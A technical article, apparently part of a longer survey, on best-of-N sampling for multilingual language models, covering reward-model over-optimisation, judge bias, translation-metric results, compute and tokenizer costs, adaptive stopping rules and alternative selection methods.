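Gupta and Srikumar also included Hindi and Punjabi. Punjabi is probably the closest these experiments come to an under-resourced language, but the prompts are translations of translations, and the judge's reliability in Punjabi is uncertain. The results are also averaged over nine languages, so they don't show whether Punjabi gained as much as the others.

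Gains could be either smaller or larger in low-resource languages. Khairi and colleagues expect both the candidates and the selection to be significantly worse in languages that a model does not support. However, selection can also help more when the generator is less consistent, as the Hindi results in the M-Prometheus experiment suggest. None of these curves shows which effect is larger in Yoruba or Telugu.

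Sha and Zhu argue in *Verifying the Subjective* that reward models that give a single score generalise poorly across cultures in low-resource settings, and they propose replacing them with structured checklists. If they are right, the gains in French or Japanese are a poor guide to gains in low-resource languages, particularly for prompts about local customs.

No replications of the open-ended curves appear to have been published in 2026. *Best-of-L* (2026), a related paper on grade-school mathematics, reports that ranking solutions from several languages together improved accuracy by up to 10 points over ranking within one language, with benefits for both high- and low-resource languages. However, on competition problems in 55 languages, best-of-N and two other ways of using extra computation all failed to generalise robustly across languages. Results in mathematics also may not hold for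 open-ended writing.

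## When the reward model and the evaluation disagree

Best-of-N always raises the reward, so a higher reward alone is not evidence that answers have improved. Khairi and colleagues used the same reward score to select and evaluate Aya Expanse 8B's answers. The score rose smoothly up to 40 samples, but the judge's net win rates over greedy answers were uneven and sometimes negative.

Khairi and colleagues attribute the contrast to imperfect agreement between the score used to select responses and the judge. The smooth reward curve is weak evidence for this, because any reward model would produce one.

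### Mismatch or noise

A mismatch can pull a win-rate curve down or bend it, but it cannot make the curve zigzag. Let w(u) be the net win rate of answers whose reward is at percentile u among all the generator's answers to a prompt. With ordinary samples, best-of-N returns an answer at percentile u with density N × u^(N−1), so the expected net win rate is

W(N) = ∫ w(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

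w captures any disagreement between the reward model and the judge, and it does not depend on N. Going from five samples to six changes the returned answer on only one prompt in six, so W changes gradually. Jumps between neighbouring pool sizes therefore come mostly from using too few prompts and drawing only one random pool per prompt.

The noise is large enough to produce drops in the measured curve. When the standard error is 5.7 points per language, as is typical in these experiments, the measured change from 5 to 6 samples has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the true gain from the sixth sample is 1.5 points, the measured curve still falls at that step about a third of the time.

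Values below zero are also unsurprising in the smallest pools, where the true gain over greedy is close to zero. A steady decline at large N in several languages would be much stronger evidence of a mismatch.

### How a curve turns downward

Over-optimisation happens when stronger selection raises an imperfect score while real quality stalls or falls. It can start with a small group of answers. Suppose that the top 2% of answers by reward are long and repetitive, and that readers dislike them:

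| Reward percentile of the answer | Net win rate over greedy |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | −20 points |
| 50th to 90th | +20 points |
| 90th to 98th | +30 points |
| Top 2% | −30 points |

The formula for W(N) then gives these results, with the reward assumed to be normally distributed:

| N | Average reward, in standard deviations | Returned answers from the top 2% | Net win rate over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
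| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4% | 10 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 10% | 17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% | 15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 33% | 9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 55% | −3 |

A developer who tested only N = 5 would see a gain of 17 points. With 250 prompts, they would not detect the drop to 15 points at N = 10, but they would probably detect the drop to −3 at N = 40.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves without the expense of human ratings by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. The smaller models selected answers, and the gold model scored the selected ones. As N increased, the gold score first rose and later fell.

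To describe the strength of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the generator's own. The density N × u^(N−1) is also the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. Averaging its logarithm over the returned answers gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Researchers long treated this as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. When a generator often repeats the same answer, selection has less room to change the distribution.

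| N | 5 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL bound, in nats | 0.81 | 1.40 | 2.71 | 5.91 | 10.00 |
| d = √KL | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.43 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. They chose this form using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For the peak to come before N = 40, β has to be more than about 0.3 times α, and for it to come before N = 5, more than about 0.56 times α. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, a warning for anyone planning to train one from scratch on a small set of preferences in a single language.

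Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest-reward answers, like the repetitive ones in the example. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise reduces the gain from selection but never makes quality worse, which agrees with the joint-normal model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and K is the KL budget. The gain in true reward is then at most

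σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The product pM is therefore roughly the number of training comparisons that bear on that prompt.

The preference data become the limit only if pM is below about 7 at N = 40, or below about 1,500 at N = 8,192. Small pools therefore require much less preference data, but a reward model trained in English might still have had fewer than seven comparisons that help with a question about Telugu wedding customs. The formula is an upper bound, so enough data does not guarantee the gain.

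They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), but a fit to log M itself was almost as good (0.990). The results therefore support the finding that each extra comparison helps less than the one before more strongly than they support the square root.

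### Two verdicts on best-of-N

A fitted curve describes particular models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead prove how badly best-of-N can do against a hypothetical better model. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall in average true reward is at most

R_max × C × log(R_max/ε)/N + ε√N.

R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary answers. C measures coverage, and it is larger when the generator is less likely to give the better model's answers. The bound holds once N is large enough relative to C.

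As in the bound from Sriraman and Block, a larger pool reduces the first part, which depends on coverage, and increases the second, which depends on the reward model's error. From N = 5 to N = 40, the coverage part falls to an eighth of its size and the error part grows by a factor of 2.8. By N = 8,192, the error part has grown by a factor of 40. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like ε√N, so a more careful proof could not remove this growth.

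Even with the best N, the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a shortfall proportional to ε, which is smaller when the reward model is accurate. It accepts answers at random, with a higher probability for those with higher rewards. A separate setting limits how strongly it favours high rewards, so drawing more samples does not keep strengthening the selection.

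In experiments comparing best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, the reward model made more difference than the selection method. With 8,192 samples from the small model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% when it used a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% with three larger ones. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the loss with the weakest reward model, but many of its other differences from best-of-N were within the margin of error.

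Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, because they use different measures. They measure success by win rate instead of average true reward, and the reward model's error by the share of pairs it misranks instead of squared error. Squared error is an awkward measure for best-of-N because doubling every reward changes the error but not which answer is selected. Reward models also learn from comparisons, which give no direct information about an answer's true numerical reward.

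Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal, as described earlier. This 2026 result is compatible with the 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues, whose worst cases rely on rare answers with extreme rewards. Such answers can change an average a great deal, but each counts as only one win or loss in a win rate. A developer who mainly wants readers to prefer the output therefore has some reason to trust the 2026 result. If one dangerous medical answer would outweigh a hundred slightly better ones, the 2025 analysis is more relevant.

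According to both papers, too large an N can make the output worse. As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top fraction of the pool instead of always taking the answer with the highest reward. In the example with repetitive answers, choosing at random from the top 5 of 40 gives a net win rate of about 18 points, compared with −3 for the top answer. But ordinary best-of-5 achieves 17 points with an eighth of the samples, so a smaller pool is the better remedy for a developer with a small budget.

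### Why small pools limit the damage

The earlier example of Hindi answers that switch into English was a worst case, in which the system returns a bad answer whenever the pool contains one. How often that happens depends on N and on how common the bad answers are:

| Share of bad answers among all samples | Returned at N = 5 | Returned at N = 40 | Returned at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 63% |
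| 1% | 5% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | almost 100% |

Sampling five answers protects well against rare failures, which developers are least likely to find in testing, but much less well against common ones. If 5% of a generator's answers in some language contain invented words and the reward model favours those answers, nearly a quarter of the returned answers will contain invented words even at N = 5.

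Many of the well-known failures come from pools far larger than 5 to 40 samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the gains from selecting with reward models levelled off beyond several hundred samples on problems without an automatic check. Results at that scale are weak evidence about much smaller pools, especially for open-ended tasks in languages other than English.

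### What human raters found in translation

Translation provides the best multilingual evidence on this problem, because researchers have many automatic metrics and an established way for people to mark errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Some of their systems used best-of-N, with a metric that needs no reference translation as the reward model. Others used minimum Bayes risk selection, which picks the candidate that scores best, on average, against the other samples.

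Here are the average results over 14 language pairs when the metric MetricX-QE made the selection:

| Evaluation metric | Greedy translation | Selected translation |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE, the selecting metric (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX, from the same family (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL, from another family | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL, from another family | 76.8 | 78.3 |
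| chrF, overlap with a human translation | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Scores rise sharply on the metric used for selection and on a closely related metric, and they rise significantly even on metrics from another family. Only the chrF score, which is based on matching strings of characters, falls.

Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese into English. Selection with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and the raters considered the MetricX-QE selections worse. In four of the 24 comparisons, including MetricX-QE for Malayalam, a single-metric system was significantly worse than greedy. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Each translation had only one rater, so the individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

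Selection can favor a translation that is fluent but wrong. For a Chinese sentence saying that a seller had not yet shipped an item, selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL returned a translation saying that the seller did not have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems gained from selection mainly through better fluency. Newer models already write fluently, so they have less to gain, and errors of meaning matter more.

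Combining metrics worked much better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. A combination of neural and word-overlap metrics was significantly better than greedy decoding in the human evaluation (p < 0.001), and it was the best system in every language pair except English to Hindi. A mistranslation that scores too high on one metric may rank poorly on another, as happened with the out-of-stock example.

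Evaluating with a different metric does not solve the problem if the two metrics make the same mistakes. Neural translation metrics are often trained on similar human ratings and built on similar language models, so they may overrate the same fluent errors. Best-of-N selection then favors outputs with those errors, which appear as improvements under the second metric.

The same mechanism can affect reward models and judges, but the lack of improvement in translation may not carry over to open-ended text. Greedy translations were already better than the human references, while answers to an open-ended prompt can differ much more in quality. Wu and colleagues' human raters preferred summaries that a reward model had selected from 64 candidates. A pool of 5 also has far fewer misleading answers that a metric could score too highly than a pool of 128.

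Combining reward models is worth trying. Averaging ranks avoids the problem of different scales, although ties are common with only five candidates. Suppose two reward models each correlate at 0.5 with quality. If their errors are independent, the average of their standardised scores correlates at 0.63 with quality, which at N = 5 helps about as much as raising N to 9. If their scores correlate at 0.8 with each other, the average reaches only 0.53. A second reward model trained on the same preference data may therefore add little.

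### When the judge shares the reward model's biases

A judge's random errors make a gain look smaller than it is, while errors shared with the reward model make it look larger. Suppose, for example, that true quality accounts for a third of the variance in both the reward and the judge's scores. With five samples, the true win rate over a random sample is about 69%. If the remaining variance in the two scores is independent, the measured win rate is about 61%. If half of that remaining variance comes from a shared preference for long answers, the measured win rate is about 72%, although the true win rate is still about 69%.

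In an extreme case, neither the reward model's score nor the judge's is related to quality, but half the variance in each comes from the same preference for length. The measured win rate is then 66%, when the true figure is 50%. Judging more prompts would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

The best-of-N results from Khairi and colleagues may contain some of this bias, since GPT-4o both judged the selected answers and supplied ratings for the reward model's training data. They say that training aimed for close agreement with GPT-4o. The reward model is therefore good at selecting answers that GPT-4o rates highly, but it is unclear how far native speakers would agree with its choices.

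One comparison suggests that the inflation is not overwhelming. When Command A, a different general model, selected responses by comparing them in pairs, the gains measured with GPT-4o were 7.2 points in English and 8.1 in the other languages. The reward model's gains on the same development prompts were 6.4 and 7.0. If a shared preference accounted for most of the reward model's gain, Command A should have done noticeably worse. But pairwise comparison may be a better selection method, which could hide a bias in the reward model's favour.

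Length is the easiest shared bias to look for. Suppose the net win rate is 12 points over 250 prompts. That average could come from a net win rate of 30 points on the 100 prompts where the selected answer is much longer than the greedy one, and zero on the other 150. This would not prove a bias, since a longer answer may be more complete, but native speakers should read those 100 pairs first.

Correcting for length may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a length correction to training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more on length. These results concern training, not selection, but they suggest that optimisation can still exploit other biases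 after one is removed.

### A checking procedure

A developer can look for both kinds of error with one set of saved answers per language:

1. **Plot the reward and the judge's verdict against N.** Draw 20 to 40 ordinary samples per prompt, score them with the reward model, and have the judge compare each with the greedy answer. Use the same prompts and answers for every N.
2. **Use a judge from another model family.** Check who or what labelled the reward model's training data as well. A judge from a different company is not independent if it supplied those labels.
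3. **Control for length.** Report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length and for pairs in which the selected answer is much longer.
4. **Check the language of the returned answers.** Compare the share in the wrong language at N = 1, 5 and 40. If it rises with N, the reward model is favouring those answers.
5. **Have native speakers rate a sample.** Show them best-of-5 against greedy, and best-of-40 against best-of-5, in random order and without labels.

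For the first step, testing one random pool at each N would reproduce the jagged curves described above. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues instead average over every possible smaller pool. With m saved answers sorted from lowest to highest reward, the answer in position k has the highest reward in a random subset of size N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1)/C(m, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Weighting the judge's verdicts by these probabilities gives the expected net win rate at N. With 40 saved answers and N = 5, the top answer gets a weight of 12.5% and the next one 11.2%. The same verdicts produce the whole curve, so neighbouring points no longer differ because of which answers happened to be drawn. The noise from having a limited number of prompts remains.

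A test with 250 prompts and 40 answers per prompt requires 10,000 verdicts per language. A smaller test with 100 prompts and 20 answers per prompt requires 2,000, and is enough to reveal a large decline by N = 20.

Native speakers can skip the prompts on which both systems return the same answer, which happens for about one prompt in eight when comparing best-of-40 with best-of-5. With 150 rated pairs and few ties, the standard error of the net win rate is about 8 points, so ratings on this scale can detect serious failures but not small gains. Where the reward keeps rising, the other two measures suggest what has gone wrong:

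| Judge's verdict as N grows | Native speakers' verdict | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Over-optimisation | A smaller N or another reward model |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Judge and reward model share a bias | Another judge, then another reward model |
| Flat or falls | Rises | The judge is unreliable in this language | Human ratings or another judge |
| Flat | Flat | The reward model ranks poorly, or the answers are too similar | Another reward model or more varied samples |

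## What N samples cost and when to stop

The compute needed for best-of-N grows in proportion to N, while the measured gains flatten between about 7 and 25 samples. The right N depends on how much compute each extra sample takes and whether a larger model would be a better use of the same hardware.

### Counting operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, use this rule to estimate the cost of selecting among N translations. For a generator with G parameters, a reward model with R parameters, a prompt of P tokens and answers of T tokens, their formula becomes

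2G(P + NT) + 2RN(P + T).

Best-of-N sampling uses compute for generation and scoring. If the server caches the prompt, the generator processes it once and then writes N answers. To score them, the reward model reads the prompt again with each answer.

Suppose an 8B model (8 billion parameters) writes five answers of 500 tokens to a prompt short enough to ignore. Generation takes 2 × 8 billion × 2,500, or 4×10¹³ operations. The cost of scoring depends on the reward model:

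| Reward model | Operations for scoring | Total, relative to one unscored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1×10¹³ | 6 times |
| 8B | 4×10¹³ | 10 times |
| 70B | 3.5×10¹⁴ | 49 times |

The size of the reward model can therefore matter more than N. In their first paper, Khairi and colleagues used a 70B reward model to select among answers from 8B generators. For the same number of operations, a 70B generator could have written five answers. Gupta and Srikumar got their largest gains with a 2B reward model, which adds only a quarter to the computation needed for generation.

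Long prompts increase the compute needed for scoring. With a 4,000-token document in the prompt, the generator processes 6,500 tokens if its server caches the prompt and 22,500 if it does not. The reward model also processes 22,500 tokens unless its own server caches the prompt. If only the generator's server does, even a 2B reward model needs almost as many operations as the 8B generator.

### Why scoring takes less time than the count suggests

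A generator writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must read all the model's weights from memory. A reward model processes all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, so the hardware reads its weights far less often.

Suppose an accelerator reads 3 terabytes per second from memory and sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations per second. At two bytes per parameter, an 8B model occupies 16 gigabytes, so generating each token takes at least 5.3 milliseconds and a 500-token answer takes about 2.7 seconds. Generating five answers in parallel takes about as long, because each read of the weights is used for all five. Two such accelerators running a 70B reward model could score all five in about 0.4 seconds.

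This advantage shrinks on a busy server, where each read of the weights is shared across many users' answers. The operation count is then a better guide to GPU time. The 70B reward model also needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights.

### Some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, usually produces more tokens for other languages than for English. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured this on professional translations of the same news articles. The figures below are token counts relative to English:

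| Tokenizer | French | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |

An answer that takes 500 tokens in English would take about 2,280 in Hindi with Qwen3's tokenizer, but 670 with Gemma 3's. If the two generators were the same size, three Hindi answers from Gemma would take less compute than one from Qwen. The extra tokens also lengthen the wait, since the model generates them one after another.

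The reward model has its own tokenizer and therefore its own surcharge. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that a developer can't reduce either surcharge without changing the model, because the vocabulary is fixed when the tokenizer is trained.

Prices per token can also mislead developers comparing hosted models. Serval found that Anthropic's current tokenizer used 84,000 tokens for an English text that the others encoded in 52,000 to 54,000. Comparing the price of a typical answer in the target language is safer.

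### Total compute and waiting time

Generating five answers in parallel takes five times as much compute as generating one, but the user doesn't wait five times as long. Jacobson and colleagues give three reasons why the wait still grows with N. Some answers have to queue when the server is full, each additional answer can slow the others slightly, and the system can't finish until the longest answer is done. If answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, the longest of five averages about 670 tokens and the longest of 40 about 820.

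Best-of-N also rules out showing an answer as the model writes it, because selection happens only after every answer is complete. Users of a chat product may mind this delay before the first word more than the longer total time.

### A larger model instead of more samples

Gupta and Srikumar compared answers selected from Llama-3 8B's samples with single answers from Llama-3 70B. Selection improved the small model's output, but the large model still won more comparisons than it lost. Generating one 500-token answer with the 70B model takes 7×10¹³ operations, the same as generating seven with the 8B model and scoring them with a 2B reward model. With more than seven samples, the small model used more operations than the large one and still gave worse answers.

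Tan and colleagues studied the same choice in translation, using five Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B and up to 1,024 samples. A small quality-estimation model selected the translations. On six pairs of well-resourced languages, larger models generally gave better quality for the same number of operations. The exception was the 14B model, which roughly matched a single translation from the 72B model with about eight samples.

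The English–Chinese results show how far this depends on the metric:

| System | XCOMET | MetricX (closer to zero is better) | BLEU, word overlap with a human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, one sample | 76.4 | −2.61 | 37.5 |
| 14B, best of 8 | 79.1 | −2.31 | 38.0 |
| 72B, one sample | 77.3 | −2.53 | 40.6 |
| 72B, best of 8 | 79.5 | −2.27 | 40.9 |

The 14B model's selected translations score higher than the 72B model's single translations on the two neural metrics but lower on BLEU. Neural metrics can share errors with the reward model, so the 14B model may not match the 72B model. Human raters compared only single samples with best-of-1,024, on 50 English–Japanese passages. The 14B model's selected translations scored 69.8, against 69.4 for a single 72B translation. All the single translations were sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and greedy decoding might have made the 72B model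 harder to match.

Tan and colleagues also report that the 14B model needed slightly fewer operations in this comparison. By their formula, this happens only when the prompt is at least about 0.7 times as long as the answer, because the reduction comes from processing the prompt with a smaller model. A translation prompt easily meets this condition because it contains the whole source text. But with a 50-token question and 500-token answers, eight samples from the 14B model would take about 1.4 times as many operations as one from the 72B model, not counting scoring.

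Memory is a better reason to choose the smaller model. At two bytes per parameter, the 14B model's weights take up 28 GB and the 72B model's take up 144 GB. The paper gives 114 GB for the larger model, which appears to be an error. A developer whose hardware can't hold the larger model can make up some of the difference in quality by drawing more samples from the smaller one.

This is a poor plan for a language the small model can barely write. In English–Icelandic translation, every model except the 72B one produced less overlap with the human translation as N grew, even though the score used to select translations kept rising. In one example, the translation chosen from 1,024 samples was almost entirely in Chinese. A language check would have removed it, but the translations chosen from smaller pools were mostly nonsense that resembled Icelandic.

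### Stopping when another sample is not worth its cost

With a fixed N, every prompt gets the same number of samples, even when the first answer is already excellent. Adaptive methods use the rewards so far to estimate how much another sample would add.

If the best answer so far is at percentile u, the formula that Jacobson and colleagues give for the value of continuing puts the expected gain from one more sample at

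(1 − u)²/2.

If a developer considers another sample worth drawing only when it is expected to add at least 2 percentile points, the system should stop once u reaches 0.8. This takes five samples on average, and the returned answer averages the 90th percentile. Ordinary best-of-N needs nine samples for the same average, so stopping early uses 44% fewer samples.

This is a version of the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which each box costs money to open and contains a prize of unknown value. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies it to language models. Nobody knows the full range of rewards for a new prompt, so the method estimates the stopping point from the samples as they arrive. On two English datasets, it matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples.

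The drawback is waiting time. A system that draws one answer at a time can't use parallel generation, and in the example above about 11% of prompts would need more than ten rounds. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two rounds:

1. Draw a first batch in parallel, and record the rewards and the time taken.
2. Estimate the percentile of the best reward. A simple curve fitted to the batch tends to put it too high, so a model trained on other prompts corrects the estimate.
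3. For each possible size of a second batch, calculate the expected gain in percentile. Subtract the cost of the extra answers and of the expected wait, which the first batch's time helps to predict.
4. Draw the second batch with the largest net gain, or stop if none is positive.

For example, suppose the best answer so far is at the 60th percentile, and we deduct 2 points for each new answer and 5 for the wait. Five more answers would add 24 points, and the deductions would total 15, so the second batch is worthwhile. If a slow server raises the deduction for the wait to 15 points, no second batch has a positive net gain, and the system returns its current best answer.

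They tested the method by simulation, using saved rewards for English prompts from four generators and three reward models. The table gives the reduction in total cost, counting both answers and waiting time, at the reward that best-of-40 achieves:

| How the wait depends on batch size | Cost of one second's wait, in answers | Saving without the measured time | Saving with the measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
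| Waiting costs nothing | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| No dependence | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| No dependence | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly proportional | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly proportional | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| Fully proportional | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Two-round stopping is useful mainly on a server so full that larger batches take proportionally longer. When the server can generate all the answers in parallel, it saves almost nothing over drawing 40 at once. Better percentile estimates would help, since a version given the exact percentiles saved 25% when waiting carried no penalty. One-at-a-time stopping with the same information would save 48.75%.

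One-at-a-time stopping saves much less when the pool is small. Even with perfect knowledge, it would draw three answers on average instead of five, and some users would wait through many more rounds. A developer with a budget of five is better off drawing all five in parallel.

Percentiles, like win rates, don't show how much the answers differ in quality. *BEACON* (2025), another stopping method, accounts for this spread by dividing the cost of a sample by the estimated standard deviation of the rewards. It therefore samples more when the rewards vary more, but this relies on a one-point difference in reward reflecting the same difference in quality for every prompt.

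### Stopping when an answer is good enough

None of these rules can detect a pool in which every answer is bad, because an ordinary reward model learns only which of two answers is better. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) trains a reward model on choices in which the labeller can also reject every answer. A score of zero then means that an answer is as acceptable as no answer.

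Their system splits a budget of 32 answers into two batches of 16 and stops after either batch if the best score so far is above a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the average time fell by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but the system accepted 225 bad answers, compared with 210 for ordinary best-of-32.

A second setting uses a higher threshold, which rises with the number of answers because a larger pool has more chances to contain a bad answer with a high score. If 4% of single answers to difficult prompts score above zero, the threshold for 32 answers must let only about 0.13% of single answers pass. The higher threshold reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers from 210 to 63, but it also reduced the share of acceptable answers that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%. A system that returned nothing below the threshold would have withheld 44% of its answers, and 62% of those would have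 been acceptable.

The experiment was small and very different from multilingual chat. A 270M-parameter model continued English film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human labellers. On a server that can generate all 32 answers at once, splitting them into two batches could also double the time the slowest requests take.

**A fixed reward threshold needs separate calibration for each language**, since reward models score some languages higher than others. Native speakers of each language can mark a few hundred answers as acceptable or not, and the developer can choose the score above which enough of them are acceptable. These should be the highest-scoring answers from pools of the size the system will use, because a threshold set on single answers would be too lenient. A new generator or reward model requires a new calibration. A constant shift in scores does not affect percentile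 rules, but their estimates still need testing in each language.

### Paying once by training on selected answers

A developer can also use best-of-N to build training data by selecting the best answer to each of many prompts. A model trained on those answers then responds to users with a single sample. Selecting from five answers for each of 10,000 prompts requires generating 50,000 answers. A live best-of-5 system generates four extra answers per request, so it reaches 50,000 extra answers after 12,500 requests. A full comparison must also include the compute for training and for any larger models used to generate the data.

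In *Making, not Taking*, Khairi and colleagues trained a 111B model on answers chosen by a reward model. Five large models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Command A, each answered every prompt once, and the reward model chose one of the five answers. The prompts came from an English dataset, with machine translations into nine other languages. After training, the model's average win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash on m-ArenaHard v2.0 rose from 22.8% to 43.8% across 11 languages.

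Selection accounts for only part of this rise, because the model also learned from five strong teachers. A separate test measured the quality of the training answers themselves, as win rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Source of the answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One sample from Command A | 57.9% |
| Best of five samples from DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% |
| Best of four teachers, without Kimi-K2 | 60.2% |
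| Best of all five teachers | 61.0% |

The best of five teachers' answers beats a single Command A answer by only 3.1 points, while the trained model improved by 21. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the improvement would have come from training on one good teacher's answers. Khairi and colleagues did not train a model on unselected answers, which would have settled the question.

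*Multilingual Arbitration* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison with an 8B model. One version was trained on the answers a reward model preferred and another on answers from randomly chosen teachers. In seven languages, the first version won 56.2% of comparisons and lost 25.6%, a net win rate of 30.6 points. This is strong evidence that selection can matter in training. But some of the teachers specialised in a single language or language group, so random choice often picked an unsuitable one. The gain from choosing among several answers from one capable teacher would probably be smaller.

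Generating an answer from every teacher takes a lot of compute, so Odumakinde and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone, and only that teacher writes an answer. With this method, the net win rate over random choice fell to 13.4 points. Assigning a specialised teacher to each language in advance gave 22.9 points without a reward model, so it is a sensible first attempt for a developer who already knows which models are good at which languages.

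If a reward model in a live system favours long or oddly worded answers, a developer can replace it, but a model already trained on its choices has to be retrained. Longer answers also make every later request more expensive. The model trained on reward-selected answers used 14.1% more tokens than the baselines, and the one trained with the predicted teachers used 68.4% more.

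## Other ways to use the same few samples

A system that has drawn five answers can use them without a reward model. It can return the answer to which a language model assigns the highest probability, the one that agrees best with the others, or the one that a large general model selects when given all five. It can also prompt a large model to write a new answer based on the five.

In their first paper, Khairi and colleagues compared most of these methods with reward-model selection on identical pools of five, each containing the greedy answer. The figures are net win rates over greedy decoding, in points, averaged over Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3 8B:

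| Selection method | Development, English | Development, other languages | Test, English | Test, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest likelihood | −7.4 | −4.6 | – | – |
| MBR with word overlap | 5.6 | −0.3 | – | – |
| Reward model (best-of-N) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| MBR with a judge | 7.2 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| X-MBR, which adds answers in another language | 17.6 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
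| CHOPS, a single judge call | – | – | 10.4 | 10.1 |

The standard error is about 4 points in the English columns. In the other columns it is about 1.7 points, if errors in different languages are independent.

### Likelihood and perplexity

Likelihood selection needs almost no extra computation, because the generator already computes each token's probability while generating an answer. The system multiplies these probabilities and returns the answer with the highest product. This did worse than greedy decoding in both columns, with losses of 15.2 points for Aya Expanse in French and 12.8 in German. A probable answer is not necessarily a good one, as *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) also notes.

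Length may explain part of the loss. Every extra token lowers an answer's likelihood, so choosing by likelihood favours short answers. For example, a 300-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token totals −90, while a 500-token answer with an average of −0.2 totals −100. The shorter answer is chosen even though its tokens are less probable on average.

Gupta and Srikumar instead selected the answer with the lowest perplexity, which corrects for length:

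perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1))), for an answer of T tokens.

In the example, the perplexities are 1.35 and 1.22, so the longer answer wins. The experiments used an outside model to compute perplexity, either Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2B, in a version not yet trained to follow instructions. The model was given only the answer, without the prompt, so its score mainly measures fluency.

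Perplexity selection improved answers on the Aya Evaluation Suite but could make them worse on m-ArenaHard, as happened when Gemma selected from growing pools of Llama-3 70B's answers. Gupta and Srikumar attribute the difference to the prompts. Fluency matters a great deal in a short essay, but it doesn't make up for errors such as a program that doesn't run.

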